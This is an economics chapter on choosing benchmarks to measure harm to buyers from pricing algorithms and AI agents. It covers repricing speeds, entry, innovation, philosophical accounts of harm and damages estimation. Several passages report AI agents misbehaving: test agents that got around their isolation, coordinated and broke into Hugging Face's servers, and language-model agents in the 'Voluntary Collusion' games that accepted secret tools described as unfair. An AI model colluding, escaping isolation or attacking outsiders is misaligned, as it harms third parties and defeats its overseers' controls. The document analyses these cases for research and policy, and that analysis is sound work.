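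The outcome is a Markov perfect equilibrium, so buyers lose nothing under a benchmark that keeps the sellers' speeds as they are. They lose 0.106 under a benchmark that gives both sellers the same speed. If both sellers charge 1.70 instead, buyers lose 0.101 under the first benchmark and 0.207 under the second.

An analyst should keep the sellers' actual repricing speeds in the benchmark when judging whether they did more than compete with the technology they had, but should make the speeds equal to judge whether buyers would gain from a rule that made everyone reprice at the same time. Brown and MacKay simulated equal speeds for the five retailers and found that unequal technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%. They also show that sellers free to choose their speeds would choose different ones, so keeping speeds equal would probably require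 a rule.

The fast seller is easy to overlook as the cause of higher prices because its own price is the lowest. MacKay and Brown (2021) warned the UK's competition authority in a letter that an algorithm can look competitive and still raise every seller's price. They cited a repricing service that sold 90-second reactions for $249 a month and hourly ones for $79, so even customers of the same service could react at different speeds.

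A fast seller that can commit to a rule can depart from its best reply. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, find that such a seller can raise prices substantially on its own, even if its rival only maximises short-run profit and cannot collude. Buyers can end up worse off than under collusion.

The two-seller market shows how this is possible. Suppose the fast seller's algorithm charges 1.77 if the slow seller charges 2.43, and 1.00 if the slow seller charges anything else. The slow seller earns 0.070 by complying and at most 0.069 by refusing, so it complies. The fast seller then earns 0.524, far more than the 0.337 it would get as half of the monopoly profit. Buyers' surplus is 0.324, slightly less than the 0.327 they would get from a single owner and 0.285 less than they would get if the fast seller charged its best reply. This case is extreme because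 it requires an instant reaction and a threat the slow seller believes. But it shows that a benchmark should not keep the fast seller's whole algorithm just because it keeps the seller's speed.

### Competitive prices below cost

So far, each reason for looking ahead has pushed the competitive price up. But the competitive price goes down if a sale today brings extra profit later. This happens when customers find it hard to switch sellers (lock-in) and when a seller's costs fall as it gains experience (learning by doing).

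If each customer a seller wins today is worth another 0.60 in later profit, the seller will price as if each unit cost 0.40 instead of 1.00. In the two-seller market, the Nash price falls from 1.473 to 0.897, which is below the true cost of 1.00. Each seller takes a loss on today's sales because it expects to profit from those customers later, not because it is trying to drive the other out.

A price equal to cost can then be collusive. If the two sellers agree to stop discounting and charge 1.00, buyers lose 0.102 that day, assuming later prices are the same either way. An analyst who uses cost as the benchmark will find no harm, and one who uses 1.473 will find a large benefit to buyers.

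That assumption needs checking because later prices differ between the two cases. With lock-in, the 0.60 comes from the same customers, who pay more once they cannot easily leave. An analyst who looks only at the later period may mistake those high prices for collusion, even though competition for new customers has already passed much of the profit back to buyers. With learning by doing, the 0.60 comes from lower costs, and buyers may get some of the savings through lower prices. In both cases the analyst has to add up surplus over the whole period, discounting later amounts, before deciding whether buyers lost.

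### The data each benchmark needs

All of these benchmarks require demand and current costs, as the one-shot Nash price does. They also need the following.

| What affects later profit | Additional data |
|---|---|
| A rival's price that stays in force | When each seller can change its price, how long each price lasts, and how much sellers discount the future |
| Limited stock | Opening stock, the sell-by date, any chance to restock, and the demand each seller expected in later rounds |
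| Unequal repricing speeds | Time-stamped prices, how often each seller can reprice, and the rule its algorithm follows |
| Customer lock-in | How many customers stay, for how long, what they pay later, and what switching costs them |
| Learning by doing | Unit cost at each level of past output, and how much rivals learn from each other's experience |

Repricing speeds are easy to collect, and Brown and MacKay measured them using prices on public websites. The rule a pricing algorithm follows is harder to obtain, and an outsider may have to infer it from how the seller responds to its rivals.

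When stock is limited, the analyst needs the forecasts the sellers had when they set their prices. In the two-day example, the unit goes unsold 31% of the time even when the seller prices it perfectly. If the analyst knows only that the first day's price was high and the unit didn't sell, the seller appears to have held back supply. With the seller's forecast from the first morning, the analyst could work out that 0.625 was the right price.

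## Harm over time: learning periods, entry and investment

A seller that loses money at the competitive price will eventually leave, and buyers may then be worse off than if prices had stayed high. An analyst measuring harm over a longer period therefore has to decide whether to keep the same sellers in the benchmark market.

Suppose each round is a year and staying in the two-seller market costs each seller 0.25 a year per potential buyer, however much it sells. At the Nash price of 1.473, each earns 0.223 before that cost, so both lose money and one eventually leaves. The remaining seller then charges 1.802, and buyers get a surplus of 0.291. No newcomer enters, because it would expect to earn 0.223 and pay 0.25. If both sellers charge 1.70 instead, each earns 0.304 before the cost, both stay, and buyers get a surplus of 0.508.

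Buyers who pay 1.70 lose 0.207 a year if the benchmark is the Nash price with both sellers present, but gain 0.217 if the benchmark is the lone seller that would eventually remain under competition.

### How narrow the case is

The gain depends on the fixed cost. The table assumes that no third seller can enter.

| Fixed cost per seller | Sellers that survive at the Nash price | Sellers that survive at 1.70 | Long-run harm from charging 1.70 |
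|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.223 | 2 | 2 | 0.207 |
| 0.223 to 0.304 | 1 | 2 | −0.217 |
| 0.304 to 0.552 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 0.552 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who estimates the fixed cost at 0.25 when it is 0.22 will report a gain where there is a loss. Sellers have an incentive to encourage this mistake, since they know their fixed costs and outsiders usually don't.

Even within the favourable range, a price of 1.70 is higher than the sellers need. With a fixed cost of 0.25, both break even at a price of about 1.54, which gives buyers a surplus of 0.653. At 1.70, that surplus is 0.144 lower. Keeping both sellers in business therefore justifies less than a third of the price increase.

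The range is wider if the products are identical. Competition then drives the price down to 1.00, so with even a tiny fixed cost only one seller remains. It charges 2.00, and buyers gain nothing. Two sellers charging 1.70 can each cover a fixed cost of up to 0.35, and buyers gain 0.30. Under the static benchmark, the measured loss is largest in this market, at 0.70.

### Collusion with entry, exit and better products

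Fershtman and Pakes (1999), in *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, found a similar gain to buyers in a much richer model, in which firms differ in product quality, invest to improve it, and can enter or leave the industry. They solved it numerically under two sets of rules, one that allows firms to collude on price and one that doesn't.

Prices were often higher with collusion, but only the colluding industry had price wars. A firm that is likely to leave soon has little to fear from retaliation, so it is tempted to undercut the others. Its rivals may also cut prices first to push it out. Buyers in the colluding industry had more and better products to choose from. This more than made up for the higher prices, so consumer surplus was larger with collusion.

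The result shows that buyers can gain from collusion, but not how often, since it comes from simulations of an invented industry. It also depends on firms fixing prices while still competing to invest. If they also agreed to invest less, buyers could pay the high prices without getting the better products.

Collusion does not always attract newcomers. In *Does Entry Remedy Collusion?*, Starc and Wollmann (2022) mention a ring of stamp dealers whose arrangement led its members to overbid at auctions, which deterred entry. They also cite a theoretical result that patient incumbents can keep newcomers out with credible threats.

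Starc and Wollmann study an alleged cartel among American makers of generic drugs. Prices rose by about 50% relative to those of comparable drugs, and more firms applied to make the affected drugs. Regulatory approval then delayed most of these firms by two to four years. The newcomers that stayed outside the cartel pushed prices down, and Starc and Wollmann estimate that entry cut the incumbent members' profits by three quarters. An analyst who measured the harm before the newcomers arrived and assumed it would continue would overstate the total. They also estimate that approving newcomers one or two years sooner would have been worth between $559 million and $1.3 billion to consumers.

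### When entry is wasteful

A new seller can help buyers and still waste resources, because much of what it earns comes from customers it takes from other sellers. In the two-seller market, suppose the fixed cost is 0.20 and a third seller can enter with a similar product. At competitive prices it stays out, because three competing sellers would earn only 0.120 each. If everyone charges 1.70, it enters, because it would earn 0.212.

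Buyers' surplus rises from 0.508 to 0.599 because they have more choice, but remains below the 0.715 they would get from two competing sellers. The sellers' combined profit before fixed costs rises by only 0.028. These gains total 0.118, which is less than the third seller's fixed cost of 0.20, so total surplus falls by 0.082.

Otani (2024), in *Industry Dynamics with Cartels*, estimates the waste for container shipping in the 1970s and early 1980s. Legal cartels called conferences set freight rates on the main routes. In Otani's model they also divide cargo according to each member's capacity, so a carrier that builds ships gets a larger share. The conferences raised rates above marginal cost by about 30–70% of the average rate, and the resulting profits attracted more carriers and increased shipbuilding.

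In a simulation without shipping conferences from 1973 to 1983, shippers' surplus is 2–4% higher and carriers' surplus is 17–27% lower. These changes nearly cancel in money terms because shippers' surplus was initially much larger. The main saving is in the cost of entering the industry and of building and running ships. With this saving included, total welfare rises by 2.7% in the transpacific market, 4.4% between Asia and Europe, and 64.3% in the transatlantic market, where it was initially very low.

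These figures greatly weaken the argument that conferences served their customers by stabilising a young industry. However, the calculation stops in 1983 and omits any later benefit from the extra ships. In the two-seller market, if the agreement collapsed after the third seller had entered, the price would fall to 1.370 and buyers would get 0.911 until one of the three left the market. That is 0.196 more than they would have had if nobody had ever colluded. Measuring harm only until the agreement ends would miss this gain.

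### Do high margins pay for innovation?

Higher margins encourage some kinds of investment and discourage others. Suppose a seller in the two-seller market can make a small improvement, and all prices stay the same.

| Improvement by one seller | Extra profit at 1.473 | Extra profit at 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts its unit cost by 0.01 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 |
| Makes its product worth 0.01 more to every buyer | 0.0047 | 0.0069 |

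At a price of 1.70, the seller gains less from a cost saving because it sells fewer units, but more from a better product because each customer it wins brings a margin of 0.70 instead of 0.473. Schinkel and Spiegel found this second effect for sustainable products.

Schmutzler (2010), in *The relation between competition and innovation*, reaches the same conclusion in a general model, where more competition can raise or lower investment in research and both effects occur in plausible settings. Motta and Tarantino (2017), in *The Effect of Horizontal Mergers, When Firms Compete in Prices and Investments*, find that a merger without efficiency gains lowers both total investment and consumer surplus.

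The evidence is mixed as well. Kang (2025), in *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation*, collected all 461 non-financial cartel cases discovered in the United States from 1975 to 2016 and compared the colluding firms with others in adjacent markets. While the cartels lasted, their members filed 28% more patents and spent 16% more on research. Patent filings and research spending fell back to their earlier levels when the cartels broke up. Kang attributes at least a quarter of the increase to the extra cash, and as much as three quarters to managers' expectations of future profit.

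This is better evidence than a simulation, but firms choose whether to join a cartel, and the data include only discovered cartels. The effect was also concentrated in fast-growing industries that patent heavily. Patents are a poor measure of what buyers gain, since a patent can also keep competitors out.

*Paying Off the Competition*, a study of drug makers, points the other way. It finds that affected incumbents innovated more after a court ruling made *pay-for-delay* agreements legally risky. In these agreements, the maker of a branded drug pays a competitor to postpone its cheaper version. According to VoxEU, the incumbents started more drug trials, suspended fewer and obtained more valuable patents. New entrants innovated less, though, so the effect on the whole industry is unclear.

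An analyst who counts innovation as a benefit of collusion should therefore identify the products that buyers would not have had without it. Pointing to research budgets in general is not enough, because collusion increases innovation in some industries and reduces it in others.

### Adding up gains and losses

If buyers lose in some years and gain in others, the analyst needs a total. Let $CS^B_t$ be consumer surplus in year $t$ under the benchmark and $CS_t$ the surplus observed. The harm over a window of $T$ years is

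$$H = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d^{\,t}\left(CS^B_t - CS_t\right)$$

where $d$ is the yearly discount factor (1/1.03 at a discount rate of 3%).

Suppose the fixed cost of 0.25 in the earlier market is the annual cost of equipment that lasts ten years and has no resale value, and both sellers have just bought theirs. Leaving early would save them nothing, so at the Nash price both stay for ten years, and then one leaves instead of replacing its equipment. Compared with this outcome, sellers who charge 1.70 throughout cost buyers 0.207 a year for the first ten years and benefit them by 0.217 a year after that.

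| Window | Discount rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0% | 0.98 |
| 30 years | 0% | −2.27 |
| Unlimited | 3% | −3.73 |
| Unlimited | 10% | 0.48 |

With an unlimited window, the verdict changes at a discount rate of about 7.4%. The total also offsets one person's loss with another's gain. Someone who buys only during the first ten years loses 0.207 every year and gets none of the later benefit.

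The period measured also matters in markets with price wars. *Unilateral versus coordinated effects* (Olczak, 2009) shows that consumers can do better under collusion that often breaks down than under steady prices set by firms that use their market power independently. If the two sellers charged 1.00 during price wars, which took up about 31% of the time, and 1.70 in normal years, buyers would do as well as at a steady price of 1.473. But a study that covered only the normal years would show a loss to buyers of 0.207.

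The opposite mistake is to look only at long-run prices. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two sellers use simple algorithms that estimate demand and maximise immediate profit. Their prices eventually converge to the competitive level, but before that, both sellers repeatedly jump to collusive prices and cut them again. Comparing only the long-run price with the competitive level would show no harm, although buyers overpay during each of these episodes.

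### Harm while the agents are still learning

Researchers who simulate learning agents often report only the final prices, because they want to know what the agents have learned. But buyers also pay the prices the agents try while learning, unless the seller trains its agent before using it on real customers.

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) uses a more advanced learning method than Q-learning in the same two-seller market. Each agent has one neural network that sets prices and another that estimates how profitable they will be. The agents trained for 50,000 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning needs but still nearly six years at one price an hour. Profits first fell towards the Nash level and then climbed. Over the last 5,000 rounds, the collusion index averaged about 0.30, below the roughly 0.40 that Frick gives for sellers who choose prices at random. The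 final figure is therefore a poor guide to what buyers paid in the preceding years, and the early prices may even have harmed them more.

The harm from random exploration depends on which prices the agents may try. If both sellers choose at random from the list Calvano and colleagues used, buyers lose about 0.18 per round compared with the Nash price, almost as much as when both charge 1.70. With a list of the same width centred on 1.473, buyers gain about 0.026, because they can buy from whichever seller is cheaper. Early prices can also affect later ones, as they did for the firms Baek and colleagues studied.

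The sellers' profits during training do not show whether buyers gained. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports that its algorithms took more than two million rounds on average to converge, and warns that a firm might make significant losses for hundreds of thousands of rounds first. Either low or excessively high prices can cause such losses. In the two-seller market, each seller earns 0.098 whether both charge 1.20 or both charge 2.68, but buyers get a surplus of 0.978 at the lower price and 0.031 at the higher one.

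Comparing prices in a single round can mislead. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), human participants with access to pricing algorithms started at higher prices than those without, but their prices dropped sharply in the second round, while prices without algorithms rose over time. Comparing only the first round would have made the algorithms look more harmful than they were over the whole experiment.

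The analyst should not use the simulation's discount factor when adding up this harm. Many simulations use 0.95 per round, which at one round an hour would give almost no weight to anything buyers lose after the first week. Frick avoids the problem in training by having the agents maximise average profit, without discounting. An average would not suit a measure of harm, because over an unlimited period it gives no weight to a learning phase of any finite length. With a discount rate of 5% a *year*, the six years of training get about a quarter of the total weight and the prices that follow get the rest.

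## A world without the agents

Almost every benchmark so far has kept both agents in the market and changed only how they behave. For the absence benchmark, an analyst instead removes something and works out how outsiders would have done without it. The result depends on what the analyst removes.

### Four things to take away

In the two-seller market, the analyst could remove both sellers and their agents, or just one seller and its agent. The analyst could also keep both sellers but remove their software, so that people set the prices, or keep the software but remove whatever links the two agents. The table gives the harm to buyers if the agents charge 1.70 and if they form a full cartel at 1.925.

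| What the analyst removes | What remains | Consumer surplus without it | Harm at 1.70 | Harm at 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | Nothing to buy | 0 | −0.508 | −0.327 |
| One seller | One seller charging 1.802 | 0.291 | −0.217 | −0.036 |
| The software | People who compete at 1.473 | 0.715 | 0.207 | 0.388 |
| The software | People who collude at 1.80 | 0.424 | −0.084 | 0.097 |
| The link | Agents that compete at 1.473 | 0.715 | 0.207 | 0.388 |

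If the benchmark is a market with one seller removed, even a full cartel does buyers no harm. Buyers get 0.327 from two colluding sellers and 0.291 from one alone, because having both products is worth more to them than the lone seller's lower price. The colluding sellers would each have to charge more than 1.975 to leave buyers worse off than a lone seller would, and it would not pay them to go that high. If the products were identical, the cartel and the lone seller would both charge 2.00, and the harm would be exactly zero.

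With more sellers, the analyst also has to decide what the others would do if one were absent. Three colluding sellers would charge 2.00 in this market and leave buyers with 0.347. If one seller were absent and the other two still colluded, buyers would get 0.327, so the third seller's presence helps them slightly. If its absence broke up the cartel, buyers would get 0.715, so its presence leaves them 0.368 worse off.

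A benchmark without the software requires a guess about how people would have set prices, which economists have tried to estimate for rental-pricing software. Removing the software can also change costs. If each unit would cost 1.25 to supply without the software, instead of 1.00 with it, competing human sellers would charge almost 1.70. By this benchmark, buyers who pay 1.70 with the software have lost almost nothing, but they have also received none of the savings from the lower cost.

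Removing the link comes closest to isolating the effect of cooperation, because everything else stays the same. But the link can be hard to identify. The Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues tested, for example, responded to each other only through past prices. An analyst who counted only messages as a link would have nothing to remove, and would conclude that the programs' high prices did no harm.

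### Outsiders who never dealt with the agents

Removing the sellers gives odd results because buyers want what the sellers provide. For outsiders who want nothing from the agents, the natural benchmark is a world without the agents.

In the earlier pollution example, people living near the factories are better off by 0.052 at a price of 1.70 than at the Nash price. But they are worse off by 0.608 than they would be with no factories nearby, and that is all the damage the factories do at that price. Comparing with a world without the agents therefore measures everything the agents do to an outsider, while removing the link measures only the effect of their cooperation.

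In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the two measures are probably close. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers during a test of their hacking ability, obtained a limited amount of private data and made some private evaluation data public. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so its reference point is being left alone. An analyst does not need to know what the agents gained from the attack, which OpenAI reports did not improve their scores.

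The choice of what to remove still matters. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Removing all 700 would have saved Hugging Face, but removing any one of them probably would not have, except perhaps an agent that coordinated much of the work. Removing only the agents' ability to communicate would probably have prevented most of the harm too. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Replacing the agents with people makes little sense here, since OpenAI was testing the agents themselves.

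To build the benchmark, the analyst should remove only what these agents did to Hugging Face, not every AI agent. Hugging Face hosts AI models, so it might have less business in a world with no AI agents at all, but the analyst shouldn't subtract that business from the damage the attack caused.

### The same game without a secret tool

The benchmark in Zeng and Rudzicz's "Voluntary Collusion" experiments keeps the agents and removes only their secret tool, because the victims are players in a competitive game and would have opponents in any case.

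Four language-model agents play one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about the cards they put down, and the next player may challenge them. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The experimenters offer one agent a secret tool and describe it as unfair to the others. If the agent accepts, it chooses a partner, who must also accept for the tool to work. The tool is either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints that both partners receive. The rules and rewards do not change.

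Ten of the twelve models tested accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer, but each accepted the same tools about half the time or more when the description was neutral.

Zeng and Rudzicz then measured how the tools affected play, using four small open-weight models and three random seeds. In Liar's Bar, the private channel raised the colluders' scores from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their rate of challenging other players fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. About 74% of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the other players' total scores mostly stopped rising once a tool was active, while the colluders' scores kept rising.

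The experiments also measured how equally the four players' total scores were distributed. A value of 1 means all four scored the same, and the value is 0.5 if two players split all the points evenly.

| Game | No tool | Private channel | Shared hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

Equality can fall without anyone losing points. If all four players started with 10 points and two rose to 31.80, equality would fall from 1 to 0.74 even though the other two still had 10. The stalled scores in Cleanup are better evidence of harm.

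The hints in Liar's Bar link the partners, but they also instruct them not to challenge each other and to challenge the other players instead. Removing the hints therefore removes both the link and a ready-made way to collude, which may account for part of the hints' effect. The private channel is a cleaner test because the partners have to work out their own strategy.

### When someone else would have done it

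Philosophers face a general version of this problem. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, as stated in Hanna's *Harm* (2015), an event harms someone overall if and only if that person would be better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. Counterfactual accounts are the dominant ones, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a new paper criticising them.

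Pre-emption, where one bad event prevents another that would have been as bad or worse, is a well-known difficulty. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, discusses an angry man who chokes a philosopher. The man has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. The closest world without the choking is therefore worse for the philosopher, so on the standard account the choking did not harm him.

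Two sellers charging 1.70 could offer the same excuse. If they would otherwise have agreed to charge 1.925, the standard account implies that their actual agreement benefited buyers by 0.181.

Immerman proposes comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had done nothing. The philosopher would have been better off if the man had left him alone, so the choking harmed him. This solves the problem for the choking but not for the sellers, because "doing nothing" could mean making no agreement, in which case buyers have lost 0.207, or not selling, in which case they have gained 0.508.

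Immerman accepts the consequences of the second kind of comparison in a similar case. Someone freezing to death on a lonely road promises a passing driver an enormous sum for a lift. Immerman thinks the driver has benefited this person, however objectionable the deal. An analyst who accepts this can still object to a cartel, but needs a reason other than harm relative to a world without the sellers.

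Doing nothing is also an unhelpful comparison if another person would have stepped in. Suppose two rival gangsters have orders to kill a politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would have done it otherwise. The politician is no worse off than if the killer had done nothing, so on Immerman's account this killing does not seem to be a harm.

Immerman suggests looking at sets of actions in cases with several agents. In another of his examples, one murderer drugs a witness and a partner then stabs the unconscious witness. Removing either action would have made the death more painful, but removing both would have saved the witness. The two actions are therefore harmful together, but he leaves open how to divide the harm between the murderers.

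This approach works for the Hugging Face case, where hundreds of agents took part. It works less well for the rival gangsters because the second gangster never acted, so there is no second action to remove. This gap could become important for AI agents, since OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable capabilities soon. A developer could then argue that someone else's agents would have attacked the same victim a week later.

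### Gauthier's proviso

Theories of fair bargaining also use the idea of absence. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argues that the position people bargain from must not include anything they gained by making others worse off. He calls this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take resources leave enough for others.

The proviso forbids worsening another person's situation except where necessary to avoid worsening one's own. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that I have worsened your situation if you are worse off than you would expect to be in my absence. Merely failing to improve your situation does not count as worsening it. Torek adds that if I can't avoid making one of us worse off, I must keep your loss as small as possible.

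Gauthier rejects the outcome of non-cooperative interaction as the starting point for bargaining, because the starting point has to exclude all taking of advantage, and people can take advantage of each other without cooperating. In the two-seller market, the non-cooperative outcome would be the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

By this test, a seller that charges 1.70 has not worsened the buyers' situation. They get 0.508, and without that seller they would get 0.291, or 0.366 if the other seller kept its price at 1.70. The seller could have done more for them, but the proviso does not require it to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fail the test. The exception does not excuse them, because if they had left the company alone, the agents would have been no worse off than if it had never existed.

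### Choosing a default

Computer scientists' formal definitions of harm for automated systems make the choice of benchmark explicit. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare the outcome of an action with that of a default action. They stress that the default need not be "do nothing", but they offer no general method for choosing it.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare, $d$, instead of a default action. Let $o$ be the actual outcome and $u(o)$ its value to the person affected. An action harms that person if

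$$u(o) < d \quad\text{and}\quad u(o) < u(o')$$

for some outcome $o'$ such that taking this action rather than an alternative caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The first inequality separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Not tipping a waiter could count as harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where they don't expect any. The two cases differ only in $d$. Similarly, a price of 1.70 can harm buyers if $d$ is their surplus at the Nash price, but not if $d$ is their surplus at the monopoly price.

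The causal condition deals with pre-emption by letting the analyst change the action while keeping some of the actual facts fixed. In one example, a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body, so the cannonball did not kill him. If the analyst keeps that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, the man lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Likewise, the second of the rival gangsters did not kill the politician. With that fact fixed, the politician would have lived if the first gangster had not killed him. A developer could not escape blame just by arguing that other agents would have attacked later.

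A default action and a default level of welfare can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm, because the doctor followed them. If the default level of welfare $d$ is the patient's welfare before treatment, the drug harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly caused harm, and they use the case to argue against default actions. An analyst could also find harm by making "no treatment" the default action, but would then have to explain why the guidelines are the wrong comparison.

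The same conflict could arise over pricing software. Two sellers might use the same software as everyone else in their industry and end up charging 1.70. They have harmed nobody if using that software is the default action, but buyers have lost 0.207 if the default is a consumer surplus of 0.715.

### Two versions of doing nothing

Even inaction can mean more than one thing when an agent acts repeatedly. This problem arises in training agents to avoid unwanted side effects. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares baselines for penalizing them. One is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start.

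Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if an agent had done nothing can encourage the agent to undo its own good work. In one example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. A stepwise baseline avoids this by restarting the comparison at every step, using what would happen if the agent did nothing from that point. Putting the rescued vase back then counts as a new side effect.

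But restarting the comparison can hide continuing harm. Suppose two agents raise their prices from 1.473 to 1.70 and leave them there. Buyers are then worse off by 0.207 in every round than if the agents had done nothing from the start. With the stepwise baseline, only the first round counts as harmful, because the price would still be 1.70 if the agents did nothing in the next round.

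## Estimating the but-for price from comparison markets and periods

When buyers sue over high prices, the law sets the default as a world in which nobody broke the law. Economists call this the but-for world, after the phrase "but for the infringement" in the EU standard that Maier-Rigaud and Schwalbe (2013) quote. The overcharge is the price the buyers paid minus the but-for price, which is what they would have paid in that world.

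The but-for price can be well above the competitive price, because American courts treat high prices as lawful when rivals reach them without an agreement. Assad and colleagues wrote in 2021 that pricing algorithms do not break competition law either if they learn to collude without communicating. If such lawful high prices would have continued without the infringement, the benchmark includes them, and buyers get no compensation for them.

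EU law is otherwise generous to buyers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Actions for damages for infringements of the competition law provisions* (2026), anyone harmed by a breach of EU competition law can claim full compensation. The *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023) from Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, explains that this covers direct losses, lost profits and interest, but not any overcharge the buyer has passed on. A shop that paid 0.227 too much per unit and passed 0.10 of it on to its customers can claim 0.127 as overcharge, plus any profit it lost by selling less. Courts presume that a cartel caused harm unless its members prove otherwise. The amount still needs evidence, but *Directive 2014/104/EU* (2014) lets courts estimate it when an exact calculation is practically impossible.

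### Matching the estimate to the legal claim

In the United States, the estimate must measure the effect of the particular conduct before the court. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Comcast Corp. et al. v. Behrend et al* (2013), in which cable subscribers around Philadelphia sought to sue on behalf of more than two million people. Comcast had bought some competing cable systems in the area and acquired others by trading away systems it owned elsewhere. Its share of subscribers in the area had allegedly risen from 23.9% to 69.5% in nine years.

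The subscribers had four explanations for how this raised prices:

- Comcast kept local sports programmes from satellite companies;
- it discouraged "overbuilders", companies that build a second cable network where one already exists;
- customers had fewer competing prices to compare;
- Comcast gained bargaining power over the companies that supply programmes.

The trial court let the subscribers pursue only the explanation about overbuilders. Their expert had calculated damages of about $876 million by comparing Philadelphia with counties where Comcast had a smaller share. His benchmark was a market with none of the four problems.

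The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this estimate could not support a group claim. The benchmark counties should have matched actual conditions in Philadelphia except for having more overbuilding. The dissenting judges thought the estimate was usable, noting that Comcast itself had argued that the other three explanations had no effect on prices, in which case the whole overcharge came from discouraging new competitors. The case was only about whether the subscribers could sue as a group, but the majority wrote that a damages estimate must also match the claim at trial.

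The same problem could easily arise with AI agents. Suppose buyers complain that two sellers' agents exchanged private messages and that both sellers bought their software from the same company, but the judge allows only the complaint about messages. If the buyers paid 1.70 and the price in a market with neither feature is 1.473, comparing the two gives an overcharge of 0.227. But if the price would have been 1.60 with the shared software and no messages, the buyers can recover only 0.10.

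### Three ways to compare prices

The European Commission's *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages* (2011), a draft guide for courts, describes several methods for estimating the but-for price, including comparison with the same market at another time. Wolters Kluwer's *Actions for damages* reports that the final guide of 2013 made very few changes. Oxera's *Damages Actions Directive* (2013) notes that courts do not have to follow the guide.

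Suppose the agents begin to collude in one town, and an analyst has prices from another town where they are not active.

| | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Affected town, $A$ | 1.473 | 1.700 |
| Comparison town, $B$ | 1.423 | 1.470 |

A before-and-after estimate uses only the affected town:

$$A_{\text{during}} - A_{\text{before}} = 1.700 - 1.473 = 0.227$$

This is correct if nothing else would have changed the price. A comparison-market estimate uses the two towns' prices at the same time:

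$$A_{\text{during}} - B_{\text{during}} = 1.700 - 1.470 = 0.230$$

This is correct if the towns would otherwise have had the same price, but the comparison town was already 0.05 cheaper before the collusion began. A difference-in-differences estimate removes that permanent gap by comparing the two price increases:

$$(A_{\text{during}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{during}} - B_{\text{before}}) = 0.227 - 0.047 = 0.180$$

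Subtracting the comparison town's price increase of 0.047 is correct if both towns' prices would have risen by the same amount without the collusion. If sellers' costs rose by about 0.052 in both towns, the competitive price would have risen by 0.047 in both, and the overcharge is 0.180. If sellers in the comparison town instead raised their prices because they saw the colluding sellers do so, the overcharge is still 0.227. The method would then understate the overcharge by 0.047 and also miss the 0.047 that buyers in the comparison town overpaid.

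With many markets and periods, analysts usually estimate the overcharge by regression:

$$P_{mt} = \alpha_m + \gamma_t + \theta D_{mt} + \beta X_{mt} + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

$P_{mt}$ is the price in market $m$ at time $t$, $\alpha_m$ captures permanent differences between markets, and $\gamma_t$ captures changes that affect all markets equally. $D_{mt}$ is 1 where and when the sellers collude and 0 otherwise, so $\theta$ is the overcharge. $X_{mt}$ contains other influences, such as local costs, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is the unexplained remainder. The French courts' method sheet, *Which economic methods should be used to assess damage* (2024), also requires comparisons to allow for outside influences on prices.

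None of these methods can establish what would have been lawful. Suppose prices in the affected town were already at 1.60 before the agreement, because the sellers had learned not to undercut each other, and rose to 1.70 afterward. A before-and-after estimate then gives an overcharge of 0.10. The table shows which figure applies to each legal claim when the price is 1.70.

| What happened | But-for price | Overcharge |
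|---|---|---|
| An unlawful agreement replaced competition | 1.473 | 0.227 |
| The same, but rising costs would have added 0.047 anyway | 1.520 | 0.180 |
| An unlawful agreement raised a price that lawful restraint had held at 1.60 | 1.600 | 0.100 |
| The agents reached 1.70 without an agreement, and the law allows this | 1.700 | 0 |
| The same, but a new law forbids it | 1.473 | 0.227 |

If the price was 1.60 before the agents arrived, a before-and-after estimate would be wrong under the new law, because the earlier price would reflect conduct that the law now forbids.

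Sellers who made an agreement have a reason to claim that the price would have been high without it. The folk theorem partly supports this claim, since even fairly impatient sellers can sustain a price of 1.70 without an agreement. But it is hard to see why they took the legal risk of making an agreement if they could have sustained that price without one. A court should therefore require evidence that the sellers kept prices high before the agreement, not just that they could have.

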